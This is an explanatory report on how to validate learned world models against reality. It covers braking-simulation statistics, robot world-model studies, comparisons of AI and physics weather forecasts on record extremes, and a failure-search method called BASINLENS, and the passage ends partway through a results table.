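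Two real stops from the same state will differ slightly, so even a perfect model can't match every trajectory, but the engineers can repeat the runs and compare the distributions. Suppose the car's real deceleration on a certain wet surface averages 3.8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3, while the model gives the same average with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 20 m/s and a distance of 45 metres, the car needs 3.43 m/s² to avoid the vehicle in front. If both distributions are normal, the real car falls short of this in 11% of stops and the modelled car in about 1 in 10,000. The comparison of extreme values used to detect averaging would also detect this difference, and weather forecasters have scoring rules that put extra weight on extremes for similar reasons.

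Finally, the engineers compare outcomes, such as whether the car collided. Outcomes bear most directly on the decision but contain the least information per run, because a stop 1 cm short of the lorry counts the same as one 10 metres short. They are also easy to summarise badly.

### A thousand matched runs

Suppose engineers make 1,000 matched runs on a track, with a soft dummy in place of the other vehicle. The real car hits the dummy in 20 of them. The model predicts 8 of these collisions and another 4 that did not happen.

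| | Model predicts a collision | Model predicts no collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collision | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| No real collision | 4 | 976 | 980 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

The model agrees with reality in 984 of 1,000 runs (98.4%) but misses 12 of the 20 collisions (60%). The agreement rate is nearly useless, since a program that always predicted "no collision" would agree with reality in 98.0% of runs.

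In the table, the model is right two thirds of the time when it predicts a collision, so its warnings deserve attention. When it predicts a safe stop, the car still collides in 12 of 988 runs, or 1.2%. Without the prediction, an engineer would have put the chance of a collision at 2.0%, so a prediction of "safe" lowers the estimated risk by less than half.

These figures are uncertain because they come from only 20 collisions. To find a 95% interval for the share of collisions that the model catches, call the share $p$ and look for two values. At the lower limit, 8 or more catches out of 20 would have a probability of only 2.5%. At the upper limit, 8 or fewer would:

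$$\sum_{k=8}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p_{\text{low}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{20-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{20}{k}p_{\text{high}}^{\,k}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{20-k} = 0.025$$

The solutions are 19% and 64%, so the model may catch anywhere from about one collision in five to nearly two in three. The interval for overall agreement is much narrower, from 97.4% to 99.1%, because it uses all 1,000 runs. A report that gave only the overall agreement and its interval would look precise but omit the more important figure, the share of collisions the model catches.

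The model missed 12 collisions and predicted 4 that didn't happen, which isn't enough to be certain that it predicts too few collisions overall. If misses and false alarms were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

More runs help only if they contain more collisions. Measuring the share of collisions the model catches to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 92 collisions, or 4,600 runs at the same collision rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a better model catches at least 90% would take 29 collisions, and the model would have to catch all of them. Engineers should collect these collisions faster by staging conditions in which the car often fails. Because they choose the mix of runs, they must not treat the collision rate on the track as the rate on the road.

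### Results for each condition

The same thousand runs look different when the engineers separate them by road surface. Suppose they find this:

| Surface | Runs | Real collisions | Collisions caught | False alarms | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 600 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Up to 2 mm of water | 300 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 98.7% |
| Deeper water | 100 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 89.0% |

Most of the misses come from deeper water, where the model predicts a collision rate of 1% and the real rate is 12%. The manufacturer could forbid using the model for deeper water, which the wet-road approval did not cover anyway. On the other two surfaces, the model predicts 7 of 8 collisions. With so few collisions, the 95% interval for this share runs from 47% to almost 100%.

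The engineers should choose the conditions before they see the results. If they divide the data in enough ways afterwards, some groups will look very bad by chance and others will look good enough to justify approval. The conditions in the accuracy requirement are the obvious ones to start with.

Separate results also show which conditions were not tested. Suppose the track programme covered new tyres in up to 4 mm of water and worn tyres in up to 1 mm. Worn tyres in 4 mm of water are within the tested ranges of tread and water depth, but nobody tested anything like that combination. Any prediction for it is an extrapolation, and the simulator should label it as one. A simple way is to list the nearest tested conditions beside each prediction. Software can also measure how far the model's internal state is from its states during the tests, but this will miss any difference that the encoder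 has dropped.

Engineers can't assume that a model will keep making the same kind of error when it extrapolates. The world model of Quevedo and colleagues underestimated success for actions from the policy that had supplied its training data, and overestimated it for unfamiliar actions. An engineer who checked only the familiar actions and raised the model's success rates to correct for the underestimate would have made the error on unfamiliar actions worse.

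### When a physics simulator can stand in for reality

Physics simulators are faster than real robots, so many researchers compare a learned world model with a simulator instead of the real world. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports running eight robot policies from the same 300 starting states in the LIBERO simulator, then repeating the runs closed-loop in its own world model. Few laboratories could match the 2,400 simulator runs with real robots for one experiment. The world model ranked the eight policies in the same order as the simulator, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most.

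The physics simulator is an acceptable reference only if somebody has already compared it with reality for the same quantity under the same conditions, and even then the errors add up:

$$|\text{model} - \text{reality}| \le |\text{model} - \text{simulator}| + |\text{simulator} - \text{reality}|$$

If the learned model is within 0.2 m/s² of the simulator, and the simulator is within 0.15 m/s² of the track, the learned model could be wrong by up to 0.35 m/s². That exceeds the permitted 0.3 m/s², even though each difference is below the limit by itself.

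The reference should also be independent of the training data. ReSim learned what happens in dangerous manoeuvres from CARLA, so comparing it with CARLA would mainly show how well it had learned CARLA. Quevedo and colleagues similarly trained their model partly on LIBERO recordings and compared its success rates with LIBERO's. Such a comparison can still rule out a bad model before anyone pays for a test track, since there is little reason to test a model there if it cannot reproduce the simulator it learned from.

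### What the robot studies found

Robot arms suit this kind of validation because a failed grasp usually does no harm and researchers can repeat the test many times. In most studies, they measure the success rates of several policies on a real robot and in the world model, then calculate the Pearson correlation, $r$, between the two sets of rates. If each policy is plotted as a point, $r$ is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend.

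*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of real trials, with more than 1,600 across all its experiments. The Google DeepMind team adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each time, the model started from the real robot's camera images, the policy acted inside the model for eight seconds, and people judged the result. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

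They also edited the starting images to add a new background, a distracting toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then rebuilt these scenes with real props. For their best policy, the correlation across four kinds of change was 0.86, but with only four points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to almost 1. The finding that a new object hurt the policy most is more useful than the coefficient. The videos were not always physically possible. In one, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is holding something else.

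In another experiment, which looks more like safety testing, the researchers searched the model for unsafe behaviour. In one predicted scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. When they staged such scenes with props, the real robot did the same. This is good evidence that the dangers the model predicts are worth following up. It can't show how many dangers the model missed, because the researchers staged only scenes in which the model had predicted trouble. In the thousand-run example, this would mean checking the 12 predicted collisions and none of the 988 predicted safe stops.

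Guo and colleagues tested three policies on seven tasks, from folding a towel to closing a laptop, and published the success rates for each task. The model's success rate was lower than the real one in all 21 combinations, averaging 32% against 53%. The correlation between the two sets of rates, calculated from the published figures, is still 0.83. The model did worst on the laptop task. The best policy closed the laptop in 70% of real attempts but 5% of modelled ones, although the model correctly showed the arm going for the lid in most attempts. Someone who looked only at the correlation would miss this failure.

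Other models predict too many successes, which is the more dangerous error. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models using three policies and three tasks, and the tasks were easier in both models than in reality. The comparison had only five real runs for each combination of policy and task. The *DreamTrue* researchers found that the older model they used for comparison often showed the robot completing a task after the grasp had failed. These false successes inflated the model's predicted success rates most for the weakest policies.

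In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation over 12 combinations of policy and task on real robots was 0.95, and the best-fitting line was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5$$

with both in per cent. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19% in the model, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, the weaker policy would have scored 26%. This fits the earlier evidence that models handle failure badly when their data contain little of it.

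The same researchers ran Guo and colleagues' model on their own 12 combinations, and its correlation was only 0.33. Developers seldom tune a rival's model as carefully as their own, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair. But a manufacturer that buys a world model will also be using someone else's model on its own machines and tasks, so it should not expect to get the published correlation.

Small samples add noise to many of these results. *PlayWorld* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.88, using 20 real runs per policy. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its real success rate is 27% to 73%. People also compared how the robot failed. This matters because a model could predict the right failure rate for the wrong reasons, for instance by showing a robot knocking cups over when the real one drops them. Engineers trying to improve the policy would then fix the wrong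 thing. *Physical Canvas* (2026) used three batches of 20 scenes, collected at different times, for each of 12 combinations of policy and task, which gives some idea of how much the results vary between occasions. Adding state information to the model's training raised its average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89, but made hardly any difference on one of the four tasks.

| Study | Policies and runs | Reference | Correlation | Main weakness |
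|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 policies, 80 cases, over 1,600 real trials in all | Real robot | 0.86 for one policy across four scene changes | Success rates too low, invented objects |
| *WorldGym* | 3 policies, 17 tasks | Another group's real results | 0.78 | No matched runs |
| Guo and colleagues | 3 policies, 7 tasks | Real robot | 0.83 | Success rates 20 points too low on average |
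| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 540 runs | Real robot | 0.98 | Replayed actions may reveal the outcome |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | Real robot | 0.95 | Weak policies look too good |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies, 300 starting states | Physics simulator | 0.99 | No real robot |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 240 action sequences | Physics simulator | 0.94 (between ranks) | No real robot, and errors of 7 points that cancel overall |

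The correlations are not comparable with one another, because the policies, tasks and references all differ.

### A correct ranking doesn't give a failure rate

Most of these studies aim to help developers choose between policies, which only requires ranking them. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) includes a policy's risk profile among the things a model should preserve, but its main measure is still the correlation between real and predicted success.

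Some studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy $i$, researchers look at the policies $j$ that the model places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real success rate $R$. They then average over all $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j| \cdot w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the order is right, the MMRV is zero, however wrong the predicted rates are. The correlation has the same blind spot, because it doesn't change when someone multiplies all the predictions by a positive number or adds a constant to them.

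Suppose three driving policies collide in 2%, 4% and 8% of real hard-braking tests, and a model predicts 1%, 2% and 4%. The ranking is perfect, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. But if the manufacturer approves any policy with a predicted collision rate below 3%, it will approve the one that collides in 4% of real tests. Engineers with enough real runs can correct a consistent error like this one, but they first have to know that it exists and is consistent.

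A wide spread of policies also makes a high correlation easier to get. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* succeeded in between 29% and 85% of runs. A second world model, included for comparison, had a correlation of 0.91 across all eight. The three best policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of real runs, but this model predicted 67%, 69% and 67%, ranking the best policy last of the three by a very small margin. It therefore predicted a 33% failure rate for the best policy, when the true rate was 15%. Developers close to a release are usually choosing between good policies, and this model was least helpful for that choice.

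A new policy may differ from those in the validation study. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Every substantially new policy therefore needs some matched runs of its own.

The biggest limitation for a safety decision is that the tested policies fail so often. The best policy in *PrimeSim* fails in 15% of runs, 1,500 times the rate in the wet-road example, which allowed a collision in 1 of 10,000 hard-braking stops. A policy that failed at that lower rate would probably complete 300 runs without failing, and so would one that failed ten times as often. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, even if all of them take place in the real world.

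## AI and physics-based weather forecasts compared on record extremes

Robot trials are usually too few to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. Weather forecasters have far more data, because they run learned and physics-based models every day from much the same starting conditions and can compare both with the actual weather within days. In a single year, temperatures over land break local records more than 100,000 times on a fine grid, although many of these records belong to the same heatwaves. AI weather models work like the learned simulators discussed so far, except that they don't take actions as input.

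### How the two kinds of model forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An AI model instead learns from past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reanalysis that combines old observations with a physics model to estimate the weather at every point on a grid. A trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

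AI models do well on average scores partly because their developers train them to minimise such scores. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, whereas a physics run produces one possible outcome. Suppose the possible temperatures for next Tuesday have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A perfect forecast of the mean has an RMS error of $\sigma$. A perfect physics run is a random draw from the same distribution as the real temperature, so its RMS error is

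$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2} \approx 1.41\,\sigma$$

The physics run scores 41% worse even though nothing is wrong with it. This matters little for tomorrow's forecast, where $\sigma$ is small, and more for next week's.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether the AI models' lead holds for weather more extreme than any in their local training data. They compared the physics-based HRES with three AI models, GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and Fuxi (a team in Shanghai). For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the most extreme value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and counted anything beyond it in the test year as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

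Across all weather in 2020, every AI model except Pangu-Weather forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks). All three did better on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had a smaller RMS error than the AI models at nearly every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models predicted too few records. They forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. They think it probably happens because AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in a physics model are not limited to those patterns. The AI models also tended to be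 wrong about the same events, possibly because they share training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather that sets a local record may not be new to a global model. A temperature that breaks London's July record might be ordinary in Seville, and the model was trained on data from both places. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it resembled earlier extremes elsewhere.

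Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet, retrained it, and tested it on Category 5 storms. The retrained model forecast global weather about as accurately as before, but it could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

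This is unusually direct evidence that an average score can hide a missing event, because the researchers created the gap in the training data themselves and the global score barely changed, but it concerns one fairly early AI model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones, without removing any storms from the training data. The versions in operational use outperformed ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, their predicted storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, even after fine-tuning on ECMWF's higher-resolution data. In earlier comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues summarised in a May 2026 talk, AI models predicted a cyclone's path better than physics-based models but its intensity worse.

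### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison used only the cases in which a record occurred. A forecaster who always predicts an extreme gets an excellent score on such a test, because it leaves out every day on which the prediction was a false alarm. Sebastian Lerch and other statisticians named this flaw the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

Suppose a town's heat record is 40 °C. Over 100 summer days, the temperature reaches 42 °C on five days and 35 °C on the other 95. Four forecasters predict each day's temperature:

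| Forecaster | Records predicted | False alarms | Mean squared error, record days only | Mean squared error, all days | Threshold-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled: 42 °C on four record days and one ordinary day, otherwise 35 °C | 4 of 5 | 1 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Skilled but hedging: 40.6 °C on those same five days, otherwise 35 °C | 4 of 5 | 1 | 11.4 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Always 42 °C | 5 of 5 | 95 | 0 | 46.6 | 22.8 |
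| Always 35 °C | 0 of 5 | 0 | 49 | 2.5 | 0.20 |

If every record day reaches 42 °C, a forecaster who always predicts 42 °C has zero error when scored only on record days. This score is the outcome-weighted error, because the outcome determines which days count.

The last column is a threshold-weighted error, which covers all the days but counts only errors that involve the range above a threshold $t$, here the old record. For a forecast $x$ and a real temperature $y$, it is

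$$s(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x-y)^2 & \text{record predicted, record occurs} \\ (y-t)^2 & \text{record missed} \\ (x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y) & \text{false alarm} \\ 0 & \text{no record predicted, none occurs} \end{cases}$$

Each of the 95 false alarms now receives a penalty of $2^2 + 2 \times 2 \times 5 = 24$, and the forecaster who always says 42 °C drops to last place. But the penalty for a missed record is only $2^2 = 4$, so the forecaster who never predicts a record beats the skilled one who predicts four out of five. The score penalizes false alarms more than misses even when the errors are the same size. The penalty is 4 for predicting 38 °C on a day that reaches 42 °C, and 12 for predicting 42 °C on a day that reaches 38 °C.

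The score gives this result because it rewards forecasts of the mean. On the five days when the skilled forecaster expects a record, the average temperature is 40.6 °C, and a forecaster who predicts 40.6 °C gets the best score in the column. An AI model trained on squared error also learns to forecast the mean, so the score favors it. A physics run predicts either 42 °C or 35 °C and is penalized heavily for every false alarm. Neither score reflects what the town needs, since a hospital preparing for heat is unlikely to choose the forecaster who never predicts a record.

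Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran several other checks. One used only cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, so the selection didn't depend on the outcome. HRES still had the smaller error. They also varied how readily each model predicts a record, and HRES correctly forecast more records than GraphCast for the same share of false alarms.

### The ranking changes with the score

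In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues applied several scores to the same forecasts in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Zhang had led the record study, so he was partly re-examining his own result. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora from 708 start times in 2022, at lead times of 1 to 10 days. They kept the earlier definition of a record and evaluated all four models against the same reference data, the analyses from which the forecasts start.

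HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind, as in the earlier study. Its threshold-weighted error was higher than that of all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora's was usually the lowest. The counts behind these scores are more useful than either ranking. The table shows how many records each model predicted, and how many false alarms it gave, for every 1,000 records that occurred. These figures are calculated from the published error rates, which pool all lead times.

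| Model | Heat: predicted | Heat: false alarms | Cold: predicted | Cold: false alarms | Wind: predicted | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 990 | 513 | 432 | 377 | 617 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 182 | 55 | 41 | 42 | 137 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 298 | 303 | 178 | 87 | 187 |
| Aurora | 268 | 112 | 353 | 101 | 98 | 55 |

The physics-based model HRES misses about half of the heat and cold records, and the AI models miss more. But most of the heat records HRES predicts do not happen. Pangu-Weather misses 94% of cold records and 96% of wind records, yet it often has a lower threshold-weighted error than HRES at longer lead times. Someone choosing a model for storm warnings on that score alone could pick one that misses nearly all wind records.

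The better model for a warning service depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. For every 1,000 heat records, HRES misses 263 fewer than Aurora but gives 878 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For cold and for wind, the threshold is about 2 times. When people may die for lack of a warning, the true ratio is probably much higher, although frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore warnings.

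This calculation uses unadjusted forecasts, but a weather service can adjust them. It could, for example, issue a heat warning whenever Aurora predicts a temperature within 1 °C of the record. Biegert and colleagues split each model's threshold-weighted error into a part that depends on how well its forecasts separate more extreme days from less extreme ones, and a part that comes from forecasting systematically too high or too low. The models separated days about equally well and differed mainly in their systematic errors, which a service can often correct using past forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper by Biegert and others, found that AI forecasts are often more informative about extremes than HRES after such a correction. But the method fits the correction to the same data it then scores, so it measures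 a forecast's potential rather than what a service would achieve on new forecasts.

### The choice of ground truth

Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention and compared the AI models with ERA5, but HRES with HRES-fc0, the analysis from which its forecasts start. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and switched the references. The table gives the RMS error of two-day forecasts on the same set of records, which they identified using ERA5.

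| Model | Heat records, judged by ERA5 (°C) | Heat records, judged by HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind records, judged by ERA5 (m/s) | Wind records, judged by HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES has the smallest error on heat records, by 0.87 to about 1.4 °C, when each model is judged against its own reference, but the largest when all models are judged against ERA5. Its forecasts are the same in both comparisons, so the 1.4 °C change in its error comes entirely from the choice of reference data. The ranking for cold records reverses in the same way. For wind records, HRES has the smallest error with either reference.

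Neither reference is neutral, because HRES-fc0 comes from the same model as the HRES forecasts and the AI models in the table were trained on ERA5. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by also evaluating versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better. That version of GraphCast should have had an advantage, because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year. This makes Zhang and colleagues' result harder to dismiss than it would be from the table alone.

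The two references often disagree about whether a record occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports 622,799 record-breaking values for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appear in both. Some of the mismatched records fall on nearby days or in neighbouring grid cells. Still, a model that agreed perfectly with one reference would miss about half of the records in the other.

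### AI models that forecast probabilities

The AI models discussed so far give a single forecast. Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts, as weather services have long done by running a physics model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of 50 ensemble members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. An ensemble can therefore warn of a record even when its average is well below the record. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensemble models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same historical data. Two papers from October 2026 tested this by comparing AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

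Both used scores that cover every day and that a forecaster can't improve, on average, by misstating the probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for none. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes account of how extreme the record was. With $F(z)$ for the forecast probability that the temperature stays at or below $z$, and $r$ for the old record, it is

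$$\int_r^\infty \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the real temperature $y$ is at or below $z$, and 0 otherwise. Take a forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, when the record is 40 °C. If the day reaches 43 °C, the score is about 1.45, because the forecast gave too little probability to such heat. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the score is about 0.60, a penalty for the false alarm. It would also be 0.60 at 30 °C, because the score ignores everything below the record.

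| | Van Velthoven and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI ensembles | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini | WeatherGen (the operational GenCast), WeatherNext 2 |
| Weather | Heat, cold and wind over land, 2022 | Heat over land, 2022 |
| Grid and lead times | 1.5°, 2 to 10 days | 0.25°, 12 hours to 5 days |
| Main reference | ERA5 | HRES-fc0 |
| Improvement on ECMWF's ensemble for heat records | 18% to 34% at 2 days, 2% to 10% at 10 days (threshold-weighted CRPS) | 21% and 24% at 3 days (Brier score) |

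For cold records, Van Velthoven and colleagues found improvements of 34% to 41% in forecasts made two days ahead. For wind, three of the AI ensembles did 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, did 29% worse.

A model can score better across all days without forecasting better on the days when records fall. WeatherNext 2 improved the heat score by 21% two days ahead, but about 99% of that gain came from cases without a record, where it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. When records did fall, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Fewer false alarms are useful, but most people would take a claim about forecasting record heat to mean better forecasts of the records that occur.

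Wessel and colleagues found that 39% to 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than any member of ECMWF's ensemble had predicted, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any ECMWF member had predicted even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, had assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the true value.

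A simple statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics ensemble's share of missed records to between 9% and 16%. Most of its misses were therefore due to correctable errors in its average and spread. The corrected ensemble still did worse than the AI models at three days, where its Brier score for records improved by 14%, compared with 21% and 24% for the AI models. The correction also made it predict records too often.

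Readings from 5,778 weather stations offer a check that depends less on either reference. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% to 19% and WeatherGen by 7% to 16%. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. This may be partly because a thermometer measures a single spot while a forecast describes a whole grid cell. A local official who took the hottest member of an AI ensemble as the worst case would still have underestimated the heat in about half of the record-breaking cases.

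Both papers cover a single year, and their results depend on which reference data the forecasts are judged against. In Wessel and colleagues' paper, the two AI models lost most of their lead when judged against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used HRES-fc0 as the reference, three of their four AI ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's at the level of the old heat record. Their most striking figure, an improvement of 55% to 62% for heat far beyond the old record, is based on only 28 real cases, and ECMWF's ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often.

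### Whether the models reach a limit

Both sides agree that AI models that produce a single forecast predict too few records. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about whether a different kind of AI model can fix it. Zhang and colleagues' main evidence for a limit was that the errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that a perfect forecast of the mean can show the same pattern. For example, if the possible temperatures for a day are normally distributed around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the forecast is always 38 °C, the error grows as the actual temperature rises further above 38 °C.

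| Days included | Average temperature on those days (°C) | Average shortfall of the forecast (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 | 3.1 |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 | 4.7 |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 | 6.6 |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, even though the forecast has no upper limit and no flaw. Growing errors alone therefore don't prove that AI models can't extrapolate.

But this argument doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same records. A perfect physics run drawn from the same distribution would also average 38 °C, whatever the real temperature was, so it would fall short by as much on average, but HRES fell short by less. HRES may contain more information about extremes, or it may predict them more often, as its many false alarms for heat suggest. The reference data may also favour it. For temperature, the October papers make the last two explanations plausible.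 For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so part of the original finding still holds.

The evidence now shows that AI models can forecast at least some record heat, but not that they can forecast every kind of extreme. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. Temperature is also an easy case, because it varies smoothly and provides many records each year. The AI model failed in the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, which remains the clearest test of an event with no counterpart in the training data.

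### Running both kinds of model

Some major forecasting centres already use AI models alongside physics-based ones, the researcher Leonardo Olivetti says in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). ECMWF has developed its own AI system, AIFS, in addition to its physics-based models. Fischer told Tandon that the record study was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, and a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) called them indispensable for the most extreme events. The October results weaken the case for physics-based models for heat, but those models are still needed.

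Most AI models still depend on physics models for their input. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 start from ECMWF's analyses, which combine new observations with a physics-based forecast. Their training data came from the same kind of process. A service that shut down its physics model would lose this starting point as well as a second forecast. Some newer models predict directly from observations, so this dependence may not last.

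The public also rarely sees a model's raw output. Weather services correct it statistically, combine it with output from other models, and have meteorologists review the result. Forecasting centres are beginning to add AI models to these combinations, according to Wessel and colleagues, who recommend testing the whole process because a fault in one model may or may not reach the final forecast.

A second model helps more when it predicts events that the first one misses. If a service had warned of record heat in 2022 whenever either HRES or Aurora predicted it, it would have caught between 531 and 799 of every 1,000 records, with 990 to 1,102 false alarms. It would have caught only 531 if HRES had predicted every record that Aurora did. The published totals aren't enough to narrow the range, but a service could narrow it by counting the records in its own archive that only one of the models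 predicted. It would have to repeat the count after each major update. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022, and Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing the newer probabilistic AI models.

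## Searching for the cases where the model fails

Thousands of heat records are set around the world each year, so weather forecasters can wait for them to see how a model handles extreme heat. A carmaker's engineers have to search for the conditions in which a model fails, because they can't wait for thousands of crashes on standing water.

Engineers may be looking for inputs on which the world model itself predicts wrongly. This requires ground truth for every candidate, which limits how many they can try. Or they may be using the model to look for failures of another system, such as a braking controller. They can then try many more cases, because they use the model's predictions to judge whether the controller failed, but any error in the model carries over into the result.

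### Finding inputs that the model gets wrong

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, describe a method called BASINLENS for finding a world model's worst predictions with few tries. Their main experiments use PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a block towards a goal. The search has six steps:

1. List the valid inputs. An input is a starting arrangement of the pusher, the block and the goal, with two coordinates each. Five permitted values for each of the six coordinates give 15,625 arrangements. Dropping those in which the block starts too close to the pusher or the goal leaves 12,016.
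2. Define a risk score. Run the task from one arrangement with eight different random seeds, have the world model predict the same runs, and measure the squared error of each final prediction. The score is a CVaR, here the average of the worst four of the eight errors. Arrangements in which too little happens lose points.
3. Score three arrangements chosen at random.
4. Make global proposals. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score $\mu$ of every untried arrangement and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate. Propose the 16 arrangements with the highest $\mu + 0.35\,\sigma$.
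5. Make local proposals. Take the four worst arrangements found so far and change one coordinate at a time to any other permitted value.
6. Score the most promising proposal from either list, then repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

The global proposals keep the search from getting stuck near the first bad arrangement it finds, while the local ones explore around the worst arrangements found so far. Shi and colleagues compared this method with standard Bayesian optimisation, which makes only global proposals. They ran each search 64 times and counted how often it found a severe failure, meaning a score of at least 1.60.

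| Arrangements tried | BASINLENS | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
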